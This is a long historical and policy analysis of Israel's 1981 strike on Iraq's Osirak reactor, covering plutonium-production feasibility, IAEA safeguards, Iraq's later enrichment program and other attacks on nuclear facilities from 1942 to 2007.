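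Secret production would have gone on for months in front of these people. In the State Department's scenario, Iraq would have loaded 20 to 30 uranium assemblies every six weeks, or 150 to 200 a year, containing five to seven tonnes of uranium. Reiter reports that one bomb would have required some 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool. Each rod was about a meter long and weighed up to 20 kilograms. The operators would also have had to rearrange the core before visits and falsify their records.

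A blanket's heat would also have made it hard to disguise. Herbert Kouts, who headed the nuclear energy department at Brookhaven National Laboratory, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that a blanket would probably give off as much as 10% of the reactor's heat. Removing several megawatts of heat takes a cooling system that visitors would very likely notice. Iraq would then have had to move the rods in heavy shielded containers and dissolve several tonnes of uranium for each bomb, since each kilogram would contain only about a gram of plutonium.

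### French control of the fuel

Even if nobody at the site had noticed plutonium production, Iraq would have needed unusual amounts of fuel, which only France supplied. Gruemm estimated that full production would use several reactor cores' worth of fuel a year.

By 1981 Iraq had received one core of fuel, which held about 12 kilograms of uranium. The Congressional Research Service assumed that operators would replace fuel when 30% of it was used up. At half a kilogram of plutonium per kilogram of uranium fissioned, one core would yield less than 2 kilograms, so a bomb with 5 kilograms of plutonium would take about three cores. If France had stopped deliveries at the first sign of misuse, Iraq could not have reached 5 kilograms even by using up 60% of the core it had.

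France also tried to replace the reactor's fuel with Caramel, which its engineers developed in the late 1970s. Caramel was enriched to only about 7%, enough to run the reactor but too little for the core of a bomb. It was also less suited to secret plutonium production because it consists mostly of uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons that would otherwise reach any hidden uranium. More of the plutonium would therefore form inside fuel that France and the IAEA were counting.

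Iraq refused Caramel fuel, which France could not yet supply commercially, so France sent the weapons-grade fuel in 1980 as originally agreed. By December 1981, after the raid, France had decided to offer only low-enriched fuel for any replacement reactor. A British telegram from that month, in NonPro Archive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023), describes slow talks in which the Iraqis seemed unsure what type of fuel they wanted.

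Reiter finds no solid evidence for some writers' claim that the raid caused France's harder line. François Mitterrand, who took office in May 1981, before the raid, favored tighter nuclear export controls than earlier French presidents. France might have insisted on Caramel anyway once it was on the market. But France had already given way once, and it had a valuable contract to protect. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) reported on leaked documents that show secret French plans to keep Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. The documents suggest that France took the danger more seriously than its public defense of the sale implied.

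### Whether inspections would have worked

The best-known critic of the inspections was Roger Richter, an American IAEA inspector who resigned that June to testify before the Senate committee. He said inspectors would visit Osirak only three times a year, with weeks of notice, and Iraq could remove secret uranium from the reactor within days. The reactor had no cameras, though they might not have proved much, because operators of research reactors often move samples in and out.

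Richter also pointed to gaps in the rules. Inspectors could enter the hot cells that Italy had supplied only if Iraq declared that they held nuclear material. Safeguards did not cover 100 tons of uranium concentrate that Iraq had bought from Portugal and could have made into targets for the reactor. Iraq could veto inspectors by nationality and had admitted only Soviet and Hungarian ones since 1976. Richter estimated that the reactor could have produced 17 to 24 kilograms of plutonium a year. Senator Alan Cranston, who had invited him, cited internal IAEA papers that put its potential output at up to three bombs' worth, according to JTA's *Cranston Presents IAEA Documents Showing Iraq Could Have Produced Up to Three A-Bombs*.

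Gruemm replied that Richter had never been to Iraq, and that inspectors had made few visits because the reactor was not running and the site held too little uranium for a bomb. The agency intended to visit every two weeks once more fuel arrived. It planned to add tamper-proof cameras later, when the fuel had become highly radioactive and visits could be less frequent. The safeguards agreement already allowed up to 50 person-days of inspection a year at each reactor, including some unannounced visits.

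The hearing record also contains a rebuttal, headed "IAEA comments," that American officials apparently wrote and showed to the agency. According to the rebuttal, Iraq would have broken the NPT if it had failed to declare the hot cells once they held nuclear material. That would not have worried a government already breaking the treaty. Gruemm argued more convincingly that the hot cells were useless without plutonium, which Iraq could make only in the reactor, where inspectors would be looking.

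But the rebuttal concedes one of Richter's main points, that the checks made up to then would not have been enough to detect secret plutonium production in a working reactor. The two sides differed over whether the IAEA would have introduced better checks in time. The agency was still negotiating the detailed arrangements when Israel struck. Gruemm wrote that Iraq had indicated it would accept any approach that did not single it out. That December, the GAO (1981), Congress's auditing arm, testified that IAEA safeguards needed substantial improvement and that their effectiveness was largely a matter of judgment.

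The war with Iran could have given Iraq excuses to keep inspectors away. After the Iranian raid of 1980, Iraq shut them out for a few months, and in January 1981 they had to work at night under a blackout. Reiter responds that some French technicians stayed throughout and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel. But the reactor had not started, so Iraq had no plutonium to hide, and a similar gap in inspections in the mid-1980s would have been more dangerous.

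Iraqi scientists have disagreed about their chances of evading inspections at Osirak, though *Osirak Revisited* (Lewis, 2005) describes them as unanimous that the reactor was not part of a secret weapons program. Imad Khadduri called the idea of producing plutonium there "delusional." Khidhir Hamza wrote with the former inspector David Albright in 1998 that the Iraqis had believed they could evade the inspections, but said in 2003 that cheating with that reactor would have been difficult.

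Iraq could also have pursued a bomb openly. Gruemm quotes the Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman, who thought the safeguards were reasonable as long as a state respected them, but noted that a state could leave the NPT with three months' notice. If Iraq had expelled everyone monitoring the reactor, it could have kept whatever plutonium and fuel it had. The Congressional Research Service thought that two fresh cores would hold enough uranium for one bomb, which Iraq might finish within a few months if everything else was ready. France said it would irradiate fresh fuel before delivery to make it harder to use in a bomb.

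Iraq tried to turn its reactor fuel into a bomb after it invaded Kuwait in 1990. The raid ended French fuel deliveries, so it may have left Iraq with less weapons-grade uranium for that attempt. But if France had switched to Caramel, a low-enriched fuel, during the 1980s, Iraq would have gained little more from a working reactor.

### A training ground for a later reactor

Saddam repeatedly told aides between 1978 and 1981 that he wanted a bomb, but his scientists had no workable plan for making one at Osirak. In late 1979 they estimated that the reactor could produce about 2 kilograms of plutonium a year. One of them, Mahdi Obeidi, later described "a mismatch between idea and reality."

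Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists after 2003, found that the program was in "drift" just before the raid. Saddam had jailed two of its leading figures, and the war was draining money. According to the Arms Control Association, she concluded that a weapons effort would have needed larger facilities outside safeguards. On this account, Osirak would have helped a bomb program mainly by giving Iraqis experience in running a large reactor and handling irradiated material, which they could then have applied in an uninspected reactor of their own.

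The counterfactual then depends more on when Iraq could have built the second reactor than on Osirak's output. The French were due to stay through 1989. Even if Iraq had started work before they left, it would have had to design the reactor, find graphite or heavy water for it, and build a reprocessing plant. Eisenstadt estimated that replacing a plutonium-producing reactor would take five to seven years. On a similar timeline, if Iraq had begun in the mid-1980s, it would have had its first plutonium in the early 1990s at the earliest. Destroying Osirak delayed this plan by depriving Iraq of experience, but that delay is hard to measure in years.

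### How much delay the loss of the reactor can have caused

The raid plausibly delayed Iraq's production of fissile material for a bomb by at most about ten to twelve years. This upper estimate assumes that Iraq would have run the reactor for plutonium from late 1981 without anyone noticing, and that France would have kept sending fuel. Iraq might then have had enough plutonium for a bomb by the end of 1983. Iraq's own scientists and Albright estimated that its later enrichment work would have produced enough material for a first bomb between 1993 and 1995. The gap would probably have been longer without the extra money and staff that Saddam put into the program after the raid.

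The delay to a working bomb would have been much shorter, because Iraq had not solved the problems of weapon design by 1991. If it had solved them in 1992, with plutonium already in store, the raid would have delayed the bomb by one to three years. Hamza has said that Iraq would have had a weapon by 1990 without the raid, which implies a delay of three to five years. Reiter doubts this, because a much smaller program would have had to solve the design problems faster than the enlarged one did. In *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford 2005), a US Air Force officer estimates that the raid delayed the bomb by at least five to ten years. Iraq would then have had a bomb between 1983 and 1990 without the raid, which would have required undetected plutonium production and much faster design work. Barak's estimate of fifteen years implies a bomb by 1980, before the reactor was finished.

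All these figures assume that Iraq deceived the French and the IAEA for a year or more while using several times the fuel it had received, which it probably could not have done. If France had cut off the fuel, Iraq would have had too little plutonium for a bomb, and destroying the reactor caused little or no delay beyond depriving Iraq of experience it could have used with a later reactor.

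## How Iraq's nuclear program changed after the 1981 raid

When Israel destroyed Osirak, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was in prison. He had studied in Britain and spent four years at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Reiter says Saddam Hussein suspected him of working with the opposition. According to the Arms Control Association, Jafar had complained about the arrest of a colleague, Hussain al-Shahristani. In September 1981, three months after the raid, Saddam brought him back to the nuclear program.

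Saddam asked Jafar why Israel could have nuclear weapons when Iraq could not, and said Iraq needed something to deter further attacks. He wanted Jafar to build a weapon in secret. "From today, that's our goal," he said. A month later he gave his senior advisers his reasons for pursuing nuclear weapons, according to the summary of a captured Iraqi record, the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors Following the Israeli Attack* (1981).

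Iraqi scientists spent the second half of 1981 comparing ways to enrich uranium. According to Albright's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), the leadership formally chose enrichment late that year and gave Jafar a new organization, the Office of Studies and Development, to carry it out.

### Hiding the work inside the treaty

Jafar advised Saddam to keep Iraq in the NPT, because leaving would confirm what its enemies suspected. In an account that Reiter quotes, he said, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." IAEA inspectors could then confirm that the reactor was in ruins while Iraq worked on enrichment. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports how Jafar later described the plan to UN inspectors: "Accept the sympathy being offered for this aggression and then proceed in secret."

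Much of the early work took place at Tuwaitha, the declared research center where Osirak had stood. Inspectors still came to check the reactor fuel, but their escorts took them along routes that avoided the buildings used for secret research. The IAEA learned of many of those buildings only after the 1991 Gulf War, from aerial photographs. After this early work, Iraq built two enrichment plants to the same design but made them look different from outside. At one, Tarmiya, it also hid the power and water lines and kept security light so that the site would seem unimportant.

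Reiter adds that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to disperse their plants, mask heat sources, and fit walls that would blow out in an explosion and leave the structure standing. Iraq also considered putting reactors underground, but Iraqi officials said they had dropped the idea because of its cost, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions Relating to Iraq* (1996).

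The concealment worked. The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) noted that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy, but it found "no identifiable nuclear weapon program." It judged that Iraq could not make material for a bomb before the 1990s, and then only if it could buy a large reactor abroad. The date was about right, but the reasoning was wrong. The declassified text discusses reactors, laser enrichment and the black market as possible sources of material, but does not mention the electromagnetic method that Jafar's office had chosen.

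The evidence for the raid's effect on secrecy is stronger than for any of its other effects. In early 1981 the program centered on a reactor that French technicians were to help run and inspectors were to visit, but a year later it centered on an enrichment project that neither group knew about. Iraq had kept some secrets before the raid, too. The Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, part of the 2004 report by the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, describes large uranium purchases between 1979 and 1982, some of which Iraq never reported to the IAEA.

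### Five ways to enrich uranium

Jafar's first choice was electromagnetic isotope separation, or EMIS, which the United States had used to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. An EMIS machine turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged particles and sends it through a strong magnetic field in a vacuum. The field bends uranium-235 into a tighter curve than uranium-238, which is slightly heavier, and separate collectors catch the two isotopes. Each machine yields very little, so a plant needs many of them and a lot of electricity.

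The United States had given up the method after the war and declassified much of the technology. Iraq could read about it in published work and buy most of the equipment without running into export controls. The machines were large and had no fast-moving parts, which suited engineers with little experience. If one machine broke down, the others could keep running. Foreign intelligence agencies were not looking for it, because they assumed nobody would use such outdated technology.

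The Iraqis knew that EMIS would need years of development, and they planned to feed the EMIS machines with low-enriched uranium produced by gaseous diffusion. In this method, pumps push uranium gas through porous barriers, and the molecules that contain uranium-235 pass through slightly faster. Each EMIS plant was to produce 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium. With feed enriched to 2.5%, which contains about three and a half times as much uranium-235, Iraqi engineers expected 40 to 50 kilograms.

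Neither gaseous diffusion nor electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) went well. The diffusion team eventually made a barrier that could separate isotopes, but it failed to copy the compressors it needed, and Iraq stopped the work in 1989. Iraq also tried to buy low-enriched uranium abroad and apparently failed. It did not hire a Yugoslav company to build the first EMIS plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, until 1987. It then began building a copy at Ash Sharqat before the first plant had enriched anything. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Tarmiya was at least a year behind schedule.

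Iraq had judged centrifuges too difficult in 1981, but they became its other main hope. In August 1987 the diffusion team, led by Mahdi Obeidi, left Jafar's organization and came under Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law. Inspectors attributed the split mainly to a feud between Obeidi and Jafar and the team's belief that EMIS was too slow. Khidhir Hamza, who had worked on the diffusion program, said Obeidi had boasted to Kamel that he could enrich uranium, failed, and blamed Jafar for not supporting him.

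Obeidi's team began with an old design that used oil bearings, vibrated badly and consumed a lot of power, according to *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* from the Wisconsin Project. In August 1988 German engineers brought modern European designs to Baghdad, and the team copied them at once. Albright considers this help the key to Iraq's steady progress over the next two years. Iraq wanted a plant of 1,000 centrifuges that would produce 10 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. One IAEA inspector described an Iraqi bomb design with a core of about 18 kilograms, so the plant would have produced enough uranium for roughly one bomb every two years.

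Chemical enrichment was approaching the pilot stage by 1991, and Iraq had also experimented with lasers. Working on five methods gave Iraq some protection against failure but spread its few experienced people thinly. Jeffrey Fields writes in *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* that the program progressed fitfully from 1981 to 1987 because of organizational as well as scientific problems.

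Three of the scientists, Dhafir Selbi, Zuhair Al-Chalabi and Imad Khadduri, later complained in a joint memoir that the work was uncoordinated and that Kamel interfered. Musings on Iraq's *Review Unrevealed Milestones in the Iraqi National Nuclear Program 1981-1991* (2024) retells their account of a 1985 meeting at which one of the program's directors promised Saddam a bomb by 1990. The director had not consulted the others, who were shocked because their work was still theoretical.

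### A second reactor that Iraq never built

Iraq first tried to replace Osirak. After talks with France broke down, it began designing its own reactor in 1984 or 1985, under the name Project 182. The reactor was to run on natural uranium and use heavy water, like the Canadian NRX reactor, and would have been far better suited to making plutonium than Osirak. Its designers planned to reuse heat exchangers, pumps and generators from Osirak, where many underground parts had survived the bombing.

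The project never got beyond studies. The Iraqis had done little more on heavy water than read technical literature and take some preliminary laboratory measurements. They let the project lapse in mid-1988 because the EMIS program had priority for staff and money.

### The rush for a bomb in 1990

By Iraq's account, it formally decided to build nuclear weapons only in 1988, when it expected to have its own highly enriched uranium within a few years. The plan called for a first weapon by the summer of 1991. Construction of a weapons center at Al Athir, south of Baghdad, began in August 1988. By the end of that year, Hussein Kamel controlled almost the whole program.

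The invasion of Kuwait changed Iraq's plan. In mid-August 1990, when Iraq was still years from having enriched uranium of its own, the leadership ordered scientists to make one bomb from reactor fuel under IAEA safeguards. Iraq had a little over 12 kilograms of 93% enriched uranium from France and almost 14 kilograms of less enriched uranium from the Soviet Union. The new plan was to let inspectors make their routine visit in November and then take the fuel.

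The scientists had six months to recover the uranium from the fuel, enrich part of it further in a cascade of 50 centrifuges, and build the weapon. They had only one working centrifuge and were also behind on uranium recovery and weapon design. The work was several months behind schedule when coalition bombing stopped it in January 1991.

Iraq's quickest path to a bomb therefore used French fuel delivered before the Israeli raid, along with Soviet fuel, rather than material from its enrichment program. But this path relied on the weapon designers Iraq had assembled since the raid.

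### How close Iraq was by 1991

At the start of 1991, after nine years of work on enrichment, Tarmiya had produced only micrograms of enriched uranium. The main estimates of what Iraq could have achieved without the Gulf War are as follows:

| Step | Estimated date | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Crude device from diverted reactor fuel | Mid to late 1991, if technical problems were solved | Inspectors, reported by Albright |
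| First device from uranium enriched in Iraq | Late 1992 at the earliest | IAEA |
| First 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium from Tarmiya | 1992 at the earliest with low-enriched feed, 1993 or later without it | Albright |
| Missile able to carry the planned weapon | 1993 | Iraqi officials, reported by the IAEA |
| Enough centrifuge-enriched uranium for one bomb | 1993 or 1994 | Jafar, reported by Reiter |
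| Enough enriched uranium for two bombs | 1995 | Albright, reported by Reiter |
| Enough for three bombs a year | 1997 | Albright, reported by Reiter |

Most of these dates assume that plants still unfinished in 1991 would have worked as planned. Albright himself thought that, because of problems with the EMIS machines, they were unlikely to reach full output for many years. Fields puts a nuclear weapon capability in the mid-to-late 1990s, which allows time for such problems.

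Iraq seems unlikely to have had a bomb by August 1991 if Saddam had waited one more year before invading Kuwait, though Betts thought it might have. The only effort that could have produced one in 1991 was the rush to use reactor fuel, which Saddam ordered because of the invasion. The IAEA's earliest date for a bomb on the regular schedule was more than a year after August 1991.

The weapon itself was also unfinished. According to Reiter, Iraq had yet to fully solve problems including the explosive lenses, the neutron initiator, the metal parts and the size of the device. The design nearing completion in early 1991 was about 120 centimeters across, but a warhead for Iraq's Al Hussein missile had to measure 70 to 80. Inspectors still thought that Iraq could have completed a design for an explosive device in 1991 if it overcame certain technical problems. If they were right, the date of the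 first bomb would have depended on how soon Iraq could enrich enough uranium.

### The growth from 400 scientists to 7,000

Reiter writes that after the raid the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures have become standard evidence that the raid backfired. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, cited Reiter on the program's growth in an argument reprinted in RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak* (2012).

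Reiter's footnote cites Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Hamza, CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003). All four numbers appear in the interview. Hamza said that 400 scientists and technologists were running the program when Israel bombed the reactor, and that Iraq had invested $400 million. After the raid, he said, "we became 7,000 with a $10 billion investment."

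Hamza is a weak source for this. Kamel called him a professional liar after defecting in 1995, and Albright, who had written an article with him, came to think he was exaggerating his experiences in Iraq. Others defended him, including the former CIA director James Woolsey. Hamza was arguing for an American invasion of Iraq when he gave the interview. He also said the secret program would have made six bombs a year, twice what Albright projected for 1997.

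Hamza's two figures may not measure the same thing. The $400 million seems to cover what Iraq had spent on the French reactor and the Italian laboratories, while the $10 billion covers a decade of later work. Jafar told inspectors that the raid alone had cost Iraq almost $1 billion, more than double Hamza's figure for the total investment up to then.

Other estimates support parts of Hamza's account:

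| Source | Staff | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hamza, on CNN | 400 before the raid, 7,000 after | $400 million before, $10 billion after |
| Iraq Survey Group | At most several hundred in Jafar's office in 1982, several thousand in the program in early 1991 | |
| The inspector David Kay in 1991, reported by the Middle East Policy Council | About 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers | |
| Early outside estimates, reported by the Middle East Policy Council | | About $5 billion, later doubled |
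| CIA in 1993, reported by Albright | More than 7,000 scientists and technicians | |
| Albright | A few hundred key people | More than $1 billion for enrichment |

The figure of 7,000 was therefore in circulation more than ten years before the interview. That makes it more credible than Hamza's word alone would, but he may have been repeating it. The $10 billion figure matches the higher of two rough outside estimates. It is hard to reconcile with Albright's figure of "more than $1 billion", since enrichment was the core of the program, although Albright's figure has no upper limit.

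Hamza's account makes the program's growth sound like an immediate response to the raid, but the Iraq Survey Group found that Jafar's office took most of its first staff from the existing atomic energy commission, so opening it mainly reassigned existing staff. Iraq began to take serious steps toward a nuclear infrastructure only in the late 1980s, near the end of its war with Iran.

The raid gave the program a director, an office and Saddam's backing. Staff and spending surged about six years later, and other factors may have contributed, such as Kamel's rising power and the hope that enriched uranium would soon be available. A large increase in resources is well established, but the increase from 400 to 7,000 overstates how much of the growth can be attributed to the raid.

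### Whether a weapons program already existed

Reiter describes Osirak as part of Iraq's quest for a bomb and cites Saddam's order of December 1979. Hamza is again the source for that order. Braut-Hegghammer writes that the attack triggered a covert weapons program "that did not previously exist."

Several Iraqi scientists agree with her. Khadduri said the attack "didn't end the nuclear weapons program, it began it," according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who visited the bombed reactor in 1982, also thought the earlier program was peaceful. Lewis found that the scientists all dated the secret enrichment effort to the days just after the raid. Reiter considers Khadduri's version an overstatement.

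The scientists had reasons to say that Iraq's weapons program began only after the raid. If so, Iraq had kept its treaty commitments until Israel attacked it in June 1981. Khadduri and his co-authors wrote their memoir partly to counter what they saw as misinformation in support of American claims about Iraq. Jafar, whom Braut-Hegghammer interviewed, ran the program whose origins are in dispute.

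Some work from before the raid also complicates their account. Iraqi scientists had begun research related to EMIS in the 1970s and were already evaluating enrichment when Israel struck. But research that could one day help make a bomb is not the same as a program to build one. Hamza recalled on CNN that he and his colleagues had expected a weapon to take 20 or 30 years, and that in the meantime they would get money to build up Iraqi science. His recollection fits Braut-Hegghammer's description of a program without direction better than it fits Saddam's 1979 order, though Saddam may well have given that order when no one was able to carry it out.

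The disagreement is partly about what counts as a weapons program. If a leader's wish for a bomb is enough, Iraq had a program before the raid, because Saddam had privately told aides he wanted a bomb. If a program requires an organization assigned to produce bomb material, Iraq's began in the months after the raid. If it requires work on the weapon itself, Iraq's began in 1987, when a team under Kamel started to study what building one would require.

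The raid probably explains why Saddam gave Jafar the job of building a bomb in September 1981, but it cannot explain why Saddam wanted one. The war with Iran is another possible cause, since Iranian aircraft had also bombed Tuwaitha, but Jafar was still in prison nine months into that war. He later told inspectors that the enrichment program could not have gone ahead without the Israeli attack.

### Whether the switch to enrichment cost Iraq time

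Tamsett argues that the raid delayed Iraq's nuclear program because enrichment proved too hard for Iraq. Enrichment also used resources that Iraq might otherwise have spent on secret reactors for making plutonium. Tamsett notes that Iraq dropped one such reactor effort, Project 182, because it was competing with electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), an enrichment method.

Reiter replies that Tamsett underrates Iraq's progress with enrichment and overrates how much it lost in the raid on Osirak. Project 182, Iraq's secret reactor project, was probably a response to the raid. Without the raid, Iraq would likely have started work on a secret reactor later than it did, and it would not have had the wrecked Osirak reactor to strip for parts.

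Tamsett and Reiter also disagree about a line in the CIA's 1983 assessment, which states that Iraq's ability to make material for a weapon "depends critically" on the foreign supply of a reactor. Tamsett takes this as evidence that losing Osirak crippled the program. Reiter objects that the CIA was discussing plutonium. The line refers to material for a weapon in general, but the analysts seem to have been unaware of the EMIS project, so their judgment is weak evidence about Iraq's chances of making that material through enrichment.

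The same assessment partly supports Tamsett on foreign supplies. CIA analysts expected France and Italy to be warier after 1981 and to insist on stricter safeguards, partly because Saddam had responded to the raid by publicly asking for help in getting nuclear weapons for the Arabs. Suppliers' caution made sensitive equipment harder to get, but Iraq went on to buy a plant from Yugoslavia, centrifuge technology from West Germany and a high-speed camera from Japan.

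Tamsett is right that enrichment was slow and difficult. But enrichment delayed Iraq only if it would otherwise have had plutonium sooner, which the obstacles at Osirak make unlikely. An uninspected reactor might have served Iraq better, but Iraq had made little progress with the heavy water such a reactor needs, and the raid did not stop it from building one.

The raid may instead have brought an Iraqi bomb closer, depending on when Iraq would have turned to enrichment without the raid. Iraq chose enrichment in late 1981 and, by Jafar's estimate, would have had enough uranium for a bomb in 1993 or 1994, about twelve years later. At the same pace, it would have reached that point around 1997 if it had chosen enrichment in 1985, or around 2001 if it had waited until 1989, when the French were due to leave Osirak. On these assumptions, the raid made the date roughly four to eight years earlier.

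That probably overstates the effect, because the pace was not constant. Jafar's estimate rested on centrifuges, which Iraq began to test only in 1987 and could not make work well until German engineers arrived the next year. Much of the earlier work on diffusion and EMIS contributed little to the centrifuges beyond a trained team. If Iraq had started from scratch in 1987, it might have bought the same German help and finished only a year or two later than the program that began in 1981 would have. The raid probably brought forward the date by which Iraq could have had a bomb, but perhaps by very little.

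## What other attacks on nuclear facilities achieved, 1942 to 2007

Arguments about preventive strikes focus mostly on Osirak, but states have attacked nuclear facilities many other times. In *Attacking the Atom*, the political scientists Kreps and Fuhrmann (2011) asked whether 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 had delayed the target's ability to build a bomb. They counted an attack if a state targeted facilities connected with a weapons program in order to slow that program.

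They found that the peacetime attacks caused modest delays. The wartime attacks were less effective. Some failed as military operations, and in others the attackers did not know where the most important facilities were.

Reiter, who also looked at strikes on chemical and biological programs, was harsher, concluding that such strikes "generally fail," according to Payne, a political scientist at the University of Louisville. After the American attack on Iran in June 2025, Collins (2025), in *Military strikes won't keep Iran from becoming a nuclear state; diplomacy will*, likewise wrote that they "tend not to work." These verdicts are closer to Kreps and Fuhrmann's than they sound, because a modest delay counts as a success if the goal is only to gain time, but not if it is to keep the target from ever getting a bomb.

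### Sixteen attacks on four countries' programs

Fuhrmann and Kreps began collecting cases after Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), they explain that they looked for every strike on nuclear facilities since 1941, and for attacks that governments seriously considered but did not make. In judging what strikes achieved, they counted indirect effects as well as physical damage, for example when foreign suppliers became less willing to help a program that had been "stigmatized."

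By their count, only Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 took place in peacetime, so the finding that peacetime strikes cause a modest delay rests on two raids by the same country. Braut-Hegghammer and others dispute how much time the Iraq raid gained, and Syria's civil war makes the effect of the other raid hard to judge.

The wartime cases are also less varied than their number suggests. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes attacks on the programs of only four states that did not yet have nuclear weapons: Nazi Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. The Allies struck the same Norwegian plant several times, and Iraq bombed the same Iranian power station at least seven times. If a plant is bombed again because the first raid failed, the two raids are not independent tests of whether bombing works.

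The total depends on the definition used. *Armed Attack on (Military) Nuclear Programs* (Karimi 2026) counts five uses of force against nuclear programs up to 2025. It includes the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but not the attacks in Norway, those during the Iran-Iraq War or the 1991 bombing.

### Why early strikes work better and are harder to justify

Kreps and Fuhrmann point out that the attacks which delayed a program came well before the target was close to a bomb, but that an attacker has its weakest case in international law at that stage because it cannot point to an imminent threat. It is therefore most likely to face condemnation then.

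Early strikes work better mainly because a young program has fewer parts. Fuhrmann notes that Iraq and Syria each had one main chokepoint, which neither could easily replace without foreign help.

But the delay from an early strike is also the hardest to estimate, because a program ten years from a bomb can fail for many other reasons, including bad management, lack of money or a change of government.

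The legal half of the paradox fits the 1981 raid well. Israel claimed self-defense, but the UN Security Council condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a violation of the UN Charter. The resolution created no new binding ban, as Dolzikova (2025) points out in *Nuclear Facilities as Targets of Military Attack*, a paper for the British think tank RUSI. Governments have kept such bans weak partly to keep the option of attacking nuclear sites themselves.

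Few leaders objected when Israel destroyed Syria's reactor, and some observers concluded that other governments secretly welcomed the result. Timing cannot explain why the raid on Iraq's reactor drew more objections, since neither reactor had started running. But Iraq had declared its reactor and accepted inspections, while Syria had hidden its own from the IAEA. Israel also announced the raid on Iraq and kept quiet about the one on Syria.

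### The heavy water plant in Norway

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. German scientists chose heavy water, in which a heavier form of hydrogen replaces the ordinary kind. Their only source was the Norsk Hydro plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway.

British commandos first tried to reach the Norwegian heavy water plant in 1942 and failed. Saboteurs wrecked its heavy water equipment in February 1943, but the Germans had it working again within months. In November 1943, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the site. Dolzikova writes that this raid destroyed the plant, while Fuhrmann writes that it set back production by a few months. The Germans then gave up making heavy water there. In 1944 they tried to ship their remaining stock and equipment out of Norway, but saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it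 across a lake.

The plant was close to an ideal target, since the program needed its heavy water and could not get it anywhere else. Even so, the Allies had to attack repeatedly for more than a year. They could keep attacking because they were already at war with Germany and risked nothing diplomatically. The program depended on the plant partly because German scientists had settled on heavy water as a moderator in 1939. Graphite can also moderate a reactor, and the United States used it to make plutonium.

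It is much less clear that the attacks delayed a German bomb. Preston (2017), a student thesis, notes that after Germany's defeat the Allies learned its program had been years away from a weapon. That gap includes any delay the attacks caused, so it does not prove they were unnecessary. But German physicists had still not got a reactor running when Germany surrendered. With more heavy water they might have managed it. They would then have had to produce plutonium, separate it and design a weapon, all within the about 15 months between the sinking of the ferry and the surrender. The attacks probably delayed a German reactor, but even without them Germany would almost certainly have lost the war before it had a bomb.

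### Attacks during the Iran-Iraq War

In 1977 Israel suggested to Iran that they attack Iraq's nuclear sites together, but Iran was not interested until Iraq invaded it in September 1980. Eight days into the war, Iranian F-4 Phantoms bombed the Tuwaitha center, where Osirak was under construction. Fuhrmann says they did so on their way home from another raid. Other accounts say the attack was planned, and that it targeted the laboratories and support buildings but avoided the reactor in case Iraq had already fueled it.

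The bombs did only minor damage to the reactor. The war as a whole did more harm to the program. According to the Arms Control Association, it drained Iraq's resources and made an already dysfunctional nuclear program worse. Because the program had so many other problems, nobody can say how many weeks or months the raid itself delayed it.

Iran and Israel bombed the same Iraqi site within nine months of each other, and Iraq reacted very differently. After the Iranian raid, Saddam left the physicist Jafar in prison, and Iraq did not even complain to the United Nations or the IAEA. After the Israeli raid, he put Jafar in charge of a secret effort to build a bomb. Bombing a nuclear site is evidently not enough to provoke such an effort. Iraq may have reacted differently to the Israeli raid because Israel destroyed the reactor rather than damaging it, celebrated in public, or had nuclear weapons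 of its own.

Iraq meanwhile attacked Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr, which West German companies had begun building before the 1979 revolution. The first raid came on March 24, 1984, and others followed until 1988. They went ahead despite an IAEA resolution, backed by Iran, against strikes on nuclear installations. Fuhrmann describes them as part of a broader campaign against economic and industrial targets. If so, they probably do not belong in a count of attacks meant to delay a bomb.

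The raids disabled large parts of the unfinished plant. One of them killed a West German reactor expert in 1987, and the West German government later declined to help revive the project. Iran eventually turned to Russia, which finished the plant more than twenty years after the war.

The bombing helped delay the Bushehr power station for a very long time but had little effect on how soon Iran could build a bomb, because Iran's later stock of highly enriched uranium came from centrifuges that did not depend on Bushehr. An attack on a country's largest and most visible nuclear site can leave the parts of its program most relevant to weapons intact.

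### Iraq in 1991 and afterwards

The air campaign of 1991 was far larger than any earlier attack on a nuclear program. American aircraft bombed numerous sites, including Tuwaitha, and in January General Norman Schwarzkopf, the coalition commander, announced that coalition forces had thoroughly damaged Iraq's nuclear complex. Some plants suffered heavy damage, but many bombs missed, and other facilities were untouched because the United States did not know where they were or that they existed. Fuhrmann and Kreps cite this as one reason the bombing had limited success.

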